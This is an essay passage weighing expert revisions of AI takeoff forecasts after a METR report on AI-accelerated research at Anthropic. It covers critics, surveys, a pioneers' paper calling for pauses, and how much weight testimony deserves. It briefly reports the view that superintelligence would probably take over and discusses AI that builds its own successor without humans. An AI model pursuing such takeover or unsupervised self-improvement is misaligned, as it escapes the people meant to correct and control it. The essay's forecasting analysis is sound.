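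Others also changed their views, though some gave only their new one. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year, and thinks it would then probably take over. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check METR's result, expecting to cast doubt on it, but said the check convinced him. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had changed his view before METR's report. In *Import AI 455* in May, Clark (2026) "reluctantly" gave a chance of at least 60% that an AI able to build its own successor without human involvement would exist by the end of 2028.

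Anthropic also changed its official position. According to 80,000 Hours, the company says in a later version of its stock market filing that it has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a judgment based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

### People who held their view

Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly in November because he had already expected fast progress. He was more surprised that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speedup, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier. He thought that people who were making major updates were probably right to do so, but that their earlier estimates had been mistaken.

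Ord accepts that progress sped up, but by less than METR thinks. He treats Claude Mythos Preview as a one-time jump from a much bigger training run, and after allowing for it he finds that Anthropic's scores rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Shlegeris replies that the test scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic did not redact. That may be true, but readers can't examine the redacted evidence.

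Gary Marcus, who has long doubted that language models are a route to general intelligence, dismissed *AI 2027* as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". His doubts are mostly about whether present methods can produce general intelligence, so they provide little evidence about how sudden a takeover would be if those methods succeeded.

Hanson's objection, that broad ability comes from many accumulated contributions, is more relevant to takeoff. In a 2023 essay, *AI Risk, Again*, he still thought the sudden-takeover story needed several unlikely things to happen together. He had expected AI to need many specialized parts, and the general usefulness of language models counts against that. But several companies are nearly tied, which supports his expectation that no project would get far ahead.

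Other critics of fast scenarios accept much of the evidence for rapid progress but expect bottlenecks. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* calls the scenario the best researched case for short timelines, but its author expects substantially longer ones because the steps that aren't sped up would still limit progress. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* attributes progress in 2025 mostly to steep competition between companies rather than to technical skill alone. Naam argued more quantitatively that the feedback loop is far too weak.

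In a discussion with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he would substantially change his views if outsiders could see that AI companies were deferring to their own AI systems in broad areas, including team leadership, purchasing and control of large sums. METR's findings don't meet that description. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training.

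### What surveys ask

Surveys include people who don't write essays about takeoff, but they mostly ask when advanced AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) surveyed a standing panel of experts in April and May, along with superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests. It asked whether and when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Under its demanding definition, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

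The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Greenblatt's and Cotra's dates are almost 20 years earlier, but they refer to automating AI research, which could come well before AI outperforms professionals in every office job. The panel answered half a year before METR's report. A date for such a broad milestone also doesn't show how quickly AI would get there from today's level or move past it.

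AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the 2022 edition, which 738 people answered, the median estimate was a 10% chance that AI "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within two years of AI matching people, and a 60% chance that it would exist within 30 years. AI Impacts also asked about the feedback loop, specifically how likely it was that, once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was about an even chance.

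These results show that the loop was not a fringe idea among AI researchers even before ChatGPT, although most gave its quickest forms a low probability. The gap between 10% and about 50% shows how much the answers depend on the question. Progress could become ten times faster without producing vastly superhuman AI within two years, and a question that spells out an argument may make it more persuasive. About one in six of the people invited took part, and those with strong opinions on AI's future may have been more likely to respond. No survey since METR's report has asked about speed in this way.

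By September 2026, concern about speed had spread to senior people in the field. That month, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and others. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports their estimate that one developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers once AI reaches expert level in research and development. In one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes weeks.

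They also wrote that this outcome is far from certain, because limits on compute, difficulty in automating some work, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent many of their scenarios. They asked for mandatory reporting of incidents, independent evaluators and ways to pause some AI work. The paper is evidence that well-informed people take a fast takeoff seriously enough to prepare for it. It doesn't show how common that view is, since people who disagreed had no reason to sign, or how probable each signer thinks the scenarios are.

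### How much weight testimony deserves

Most of the November revisions rest on one report, so they should count for less than the same number of independent revisions. If one researcher's independent change of mind would double a reader's odds of a fast takeoff, four independent changes would multiply those odds by 16. Four researchers who read the same report should move the reader only a little more than one would, because an error in the report would mislead all four. Tadepalli's check adds more than most because he tried to test the result with other data.

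The people involved also talk to each other. Cotra, a METR employee, thanked Greenblatt for help with her modeling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. She had not seen the evidence that Anthropic withheld. Outsiders who accept METR's overall judgment are therefore relying on the same small group's interpretation of the same hidden data.

There are commercial interests on both sides. Clark and Pachocki work for companies whose value depends partly on investors believing that AI will soon do research. On the other side, Lovely quotes two White House advisers with backgrounds in technology investing, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who called the forecasts of doom and of imminent general AI wrong. Their administration has resisted restrictions on the industry. These interests don't show that a claim is false, but a claim is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest.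 Clark's reluctance would be stronger evidence if Anthropic were not trying to build the system he describes.

Journalists also select dramatic changes of mind, and are unlikely to write a headline about someone who read METR's report and kept the same probabilities. 80,000 Hours described its list as people its presenter trusts who had changed their minds, and the list included only one substantial critic of METR's estimate, Ord. On November 19, Defense One ran an article whose headline paired the words "I was seriously wrong" with superintelligence "as soon as next year" (Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*). The headline gives the earliest end of such forecasts, which readers are likely to remember.

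A good forecaster should expect their possible revisions to average out to their current forecast. Someone who now gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance, and expects the next report to move them to either 60% or 20%, should put a 25% chance on moving to 60%, since 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30. If they think that move is more likely, their forecast should already be above 30%. Greenblatt and Cotra were repeatedly surprised in the same direction, which suggests they had been reacting too slowly. But Kokotajlo's group moved the other way in late 2025, so we can't assume that every forecast of AI progress is too cautious.

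The evidence that forecasters have been too cautious is strongest for benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, and Christiano was too cautious about mathematics in 2021. But forecasters who respond by raising all their estimates may overestimate progress in research judgment, which would have to improve before AI could do AI research alone. Greenblatt had greatly underestimated AI on programming tasks that a computer can check, but his agents still made little progress on the AI research task he gave them.
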